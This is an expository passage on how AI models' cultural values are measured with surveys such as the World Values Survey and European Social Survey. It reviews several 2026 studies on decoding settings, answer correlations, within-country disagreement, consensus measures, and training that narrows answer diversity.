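Even when a survey score is used only to compare stated values, it depends on how the evaluator obtains the answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models in English, German and Czech. The human answers for comparison came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. The models either gave a number immediately or justified their answer step by step before giving it. Libovický also compared greedy decoding (temperature 0) with repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

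The table shows the mean squared difference between each model's answers in English and the American averages, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1. For comparison, the difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.046 between Americans and Iranians.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
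| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages. When Libovický sampled the answers, reasoning reduced the error of three of the four models but doubled EuroLLM's. With greedy decoding, reasoning at least doubled the errors of Mistral and Qwen. Depending on the settings, Mistral was either closer to Americans than Iranians are or about four times as far away.

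Part of the advantage of sampling probably comes from averaging. A national average is usually a fraction, such as 2.4 on a four-point scale, which the average of many answers can match but a single whole-number answer cannot. Libovický found that this measure needed about 100 samples to stabilise, and most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

### Do the answers hang together as people's do?

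People's opinions come in bundles. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Measures that take one question at a time miss such links, so Libovický proposed the self-correlation distance. For every pair of questions i and j, the evaluator calculates the correlation r_ij between the two answers across respondents. Each run of the whole questionnaire counts as one respondent for the model. The distance is

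√[Σ (r_ij for the model − r_ij for people)²]

where the sum covers all pairs. Suppose 100 people and 100 runs of a model answer yes or no to the questions about religion and mothers:

| Answers | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40 | 10 |
| Yes to religion only | 10 | 40 |
| Yes to mothers only | 10 | 40 |
| No to both | 40 | 10 |

Half of the people and half of the model's runs answer yes to each question, so a measure that treats the questions separately gives the model a perfect score. But the correlation between answers to the two questions is +0.6 for people and −0.6 for the model. The distance is √(2 × 1.2²) = 1.70, because the sum counts the pair of questions twice, once in each order.

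Mistral had the smallest average error, 0.022, when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers. But its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while no two of the six countries were more than 0.95 apart. The published distances seem to be rescaled, since 143 questions should produce much larger numbers, so only comparisons between them are informative. Mistral's answers also correlated more strongly with one another than people's do.

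Libovický concludes that the models' answers follow overly rigid patterns, and that good averages often come with poor structure. The second conclusion doesn't hold for every model. The correlation between average error and self-correlation distance across languages, countries and settings was −0.66 for Mistral, but +0.28 for EuroLLM and +0.12 for Qwen. The models were also sometimes within the human range, with Llama's distance from Chinese respondents as low as 0.89.

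The strong correlations may also come from the model repeating its earlier style of answering. Each run put all the questions in a single conversation, so a model that began with high numbers might have kept giving them, which would link its answers on unrelated subjects. It is also debatable whether the runs of one model should vary as people do. A model that always expresses the same view has no variation to correlate, but this is a fault only if someone wants the model to represent a population.

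*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares ten demographic groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and correlates their average answers. Models trained on Reddit posts by members of each group came closer to the survey on single questions than persona prompts did, but the correlations between their answers were less like the human ones. The trained models' correlations had a correlation of 0.09 with those in the survey, compared with 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.999 between two random halves of the survey. The trained models had slightly smaller errors, so neither method was clearly better, and both were far from the human pattern.

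### What a national average leaves out

The country averages in these comparisons hide a lot of disagreement among people in the same country. Wightman and colleagues used the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, which has 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. They asked each model every question 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and calculated how close each respondent's answers were to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

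On average, Swedes were 0.09 closer to the models than Bulgarians were. Protestants were about 0.05 closer than Muslims, and people with the most comfortable household incomes were 0.04 closer than those with the least. The differences between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country a similar social make-up.

They then tried to predict how close each respondent was to a model. Country alone explained 7 to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as 15 personal characteristics combined. Country and these characteristics together explained 28 to 43%. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about Schwartz's basic values than on the full set, which also covers matters such as climate policy and gay rights. The choice of questions therefore partly determines how much the results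 appear to depend on country.

More than half of the variation remained unexplained in every case. Some of it is survey error, but some must be real disagreement between people who share a country, age, income and religion. These figures measure closeness to a model rather than the values themselves, but they are still a good reason to report results for groups within a country as well as for the country as a whole.

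An evaluator can also measure how much a population agrees before treating its average as a standard. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, did this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. The method starts by correlating each pair of respondents' answers across a set of questions. If one shared pattern accounts for most of the agreement, the group has a strong consensus. The consensus answer to each question is an average that gives more weight to respondents who fit the pattern.

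Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to 12 sections of the World Values Survey in ten countries. They gave each of ten models six prompts, producing 60 sets of answers per country. The table shows how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and how much more of the models' agreement the shared pattern explained. The five "diverse" countries are Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States, and the five "homogeneous" ones are Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands.

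| Section | Diverse: matches (%) | Diverse: extra consensus (points) | Homogeneous: matches (%) | Homogeneous: extra consensus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80 | +23 | 88 | +12 |
| Religious values | 100 | +17 | 80 | +18 |
| Science and technology | 36 | +20 | 48 | +15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44 | −3 | 36 | −31 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually gave the right consensus answer but agreed with one another more than people do. On science, the models agreed on answers that were mostly wrong. Their consensus was stronger than the human consensus in 18 of the 24 combinations of section and country group.

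The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' uniformity, because six answers from the same model are likely to be similar, whereas the survey respondents are all different people. The questions in the happiness section help explain its result. They ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or shelter, and most people in Japan or Germany can answer "never", so human consensus there is very strong. The difference between the two groups of countries may therefore reflect wealth more than ethnic diversity.

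### Closer to the culture, with fewer different answers

Developers can raise a model's alignment score by training it on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) examined what else this training changes. They took 31 World Values Survey questions and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. They gave six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters details about each respondent, such as country, age, sex, class and education, and told the models to answer as that person. They then trained the models on the answers of 20 other people per country and repeated the test.

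Training raised the average match with the respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the models also came to give nearly the same answers for everyone:

| Measure | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for different countries (0–100) | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human choice (%) | 39–42 | 46–58 | 50 |

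The paper calls the first measure "diversity", but it compares personas from different countries, so it doesn't measure disagreement within a country. The other two are better evidence that the range of answers narrowed. The most extreme case was a version of Gemma 2 9B. Its alignment score rose by 2.2 points even though the difference between countries fell from 17.5 to 0.5, which means the model had almost stopped distinguishing between Nigeria and New Zealand.

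This trade-off comes partly from how Zhang and colleagues measure alignment. Suppose 60% of a country's residents choose A and 40% choose B, and nothing in their profiles shows who chooses which. A model that always answers A matches 60% of residents. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly, but on average matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of residents. The earth mover's distance, which compares distributions of answers, would favour the second model.

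This can't explain every case. Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. "Somewhat" would have scored better, because an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from their answers, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that "not very much" is a safe choice because it is close to several others. Other training methods, or more than 20 respondents per country, might give different results.

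### Do surveys measure culture at all?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject survey statistics as a way to assess cultural alignment. They define a culture as what a group regards as its own and what binds its members together. Survey-based studies often divide respondents by class or education, but people usually share a culture across these divisions. In Portugal, for instance, people love fado music whatever their education. They also object that matching a model to one population's answers implies that it can handle at most one culture.

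Their alternative is a set of 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. Nine Portuguese students wrote them without naming the country, as in "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" Gervásio 70B, a Llama model trained further on Portuguese, got 39.8% right, compared with 25.7% for the original Llama model. The gap was only 1.7 points on questions adapted from BLEnD, so the new test is better at detecting specialised training. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 35.8% to 77.7% when a system prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context, so it already knew many of the answers but hadn't assumed the questions were about Portugal. That isn't always a mistake, because a Brazilian asking about the republican revolution could mean a different one.

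The two kinds of test measure different things, which is the best reply to the objection. The students' instructions require factual questions with one correct answer and give a question about the abortion debate as an example of what to avoid. A model could get all 327 questions right and still advise a Portuguese family badly on divorce or the care of a grandparent. Surveys cover the attitudes that matter for such advice, including how much people disagree. The complaint about handling only one culture applies to a model's default answers, but not to tests that name a country and measure how answers change.

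A survey can show what residents of Portugal think about abortion, but not what they regard as distinctively Portuguese. Researchers should therefore present a survey-based score only as a measure of how well a model reproduces residents' answers to particular questions.

Comparing countries is also difficult because the same question may not measure the same thing everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's value scales are not comparable enough across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers found better comparability for the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Before comparing a model's distance from Sweden with its distance from Jordan, an evaluator should check that the items on each scale are related in the same way in both countries. If they aren't, part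 of the difference between the two distances may come from the questionnaire.
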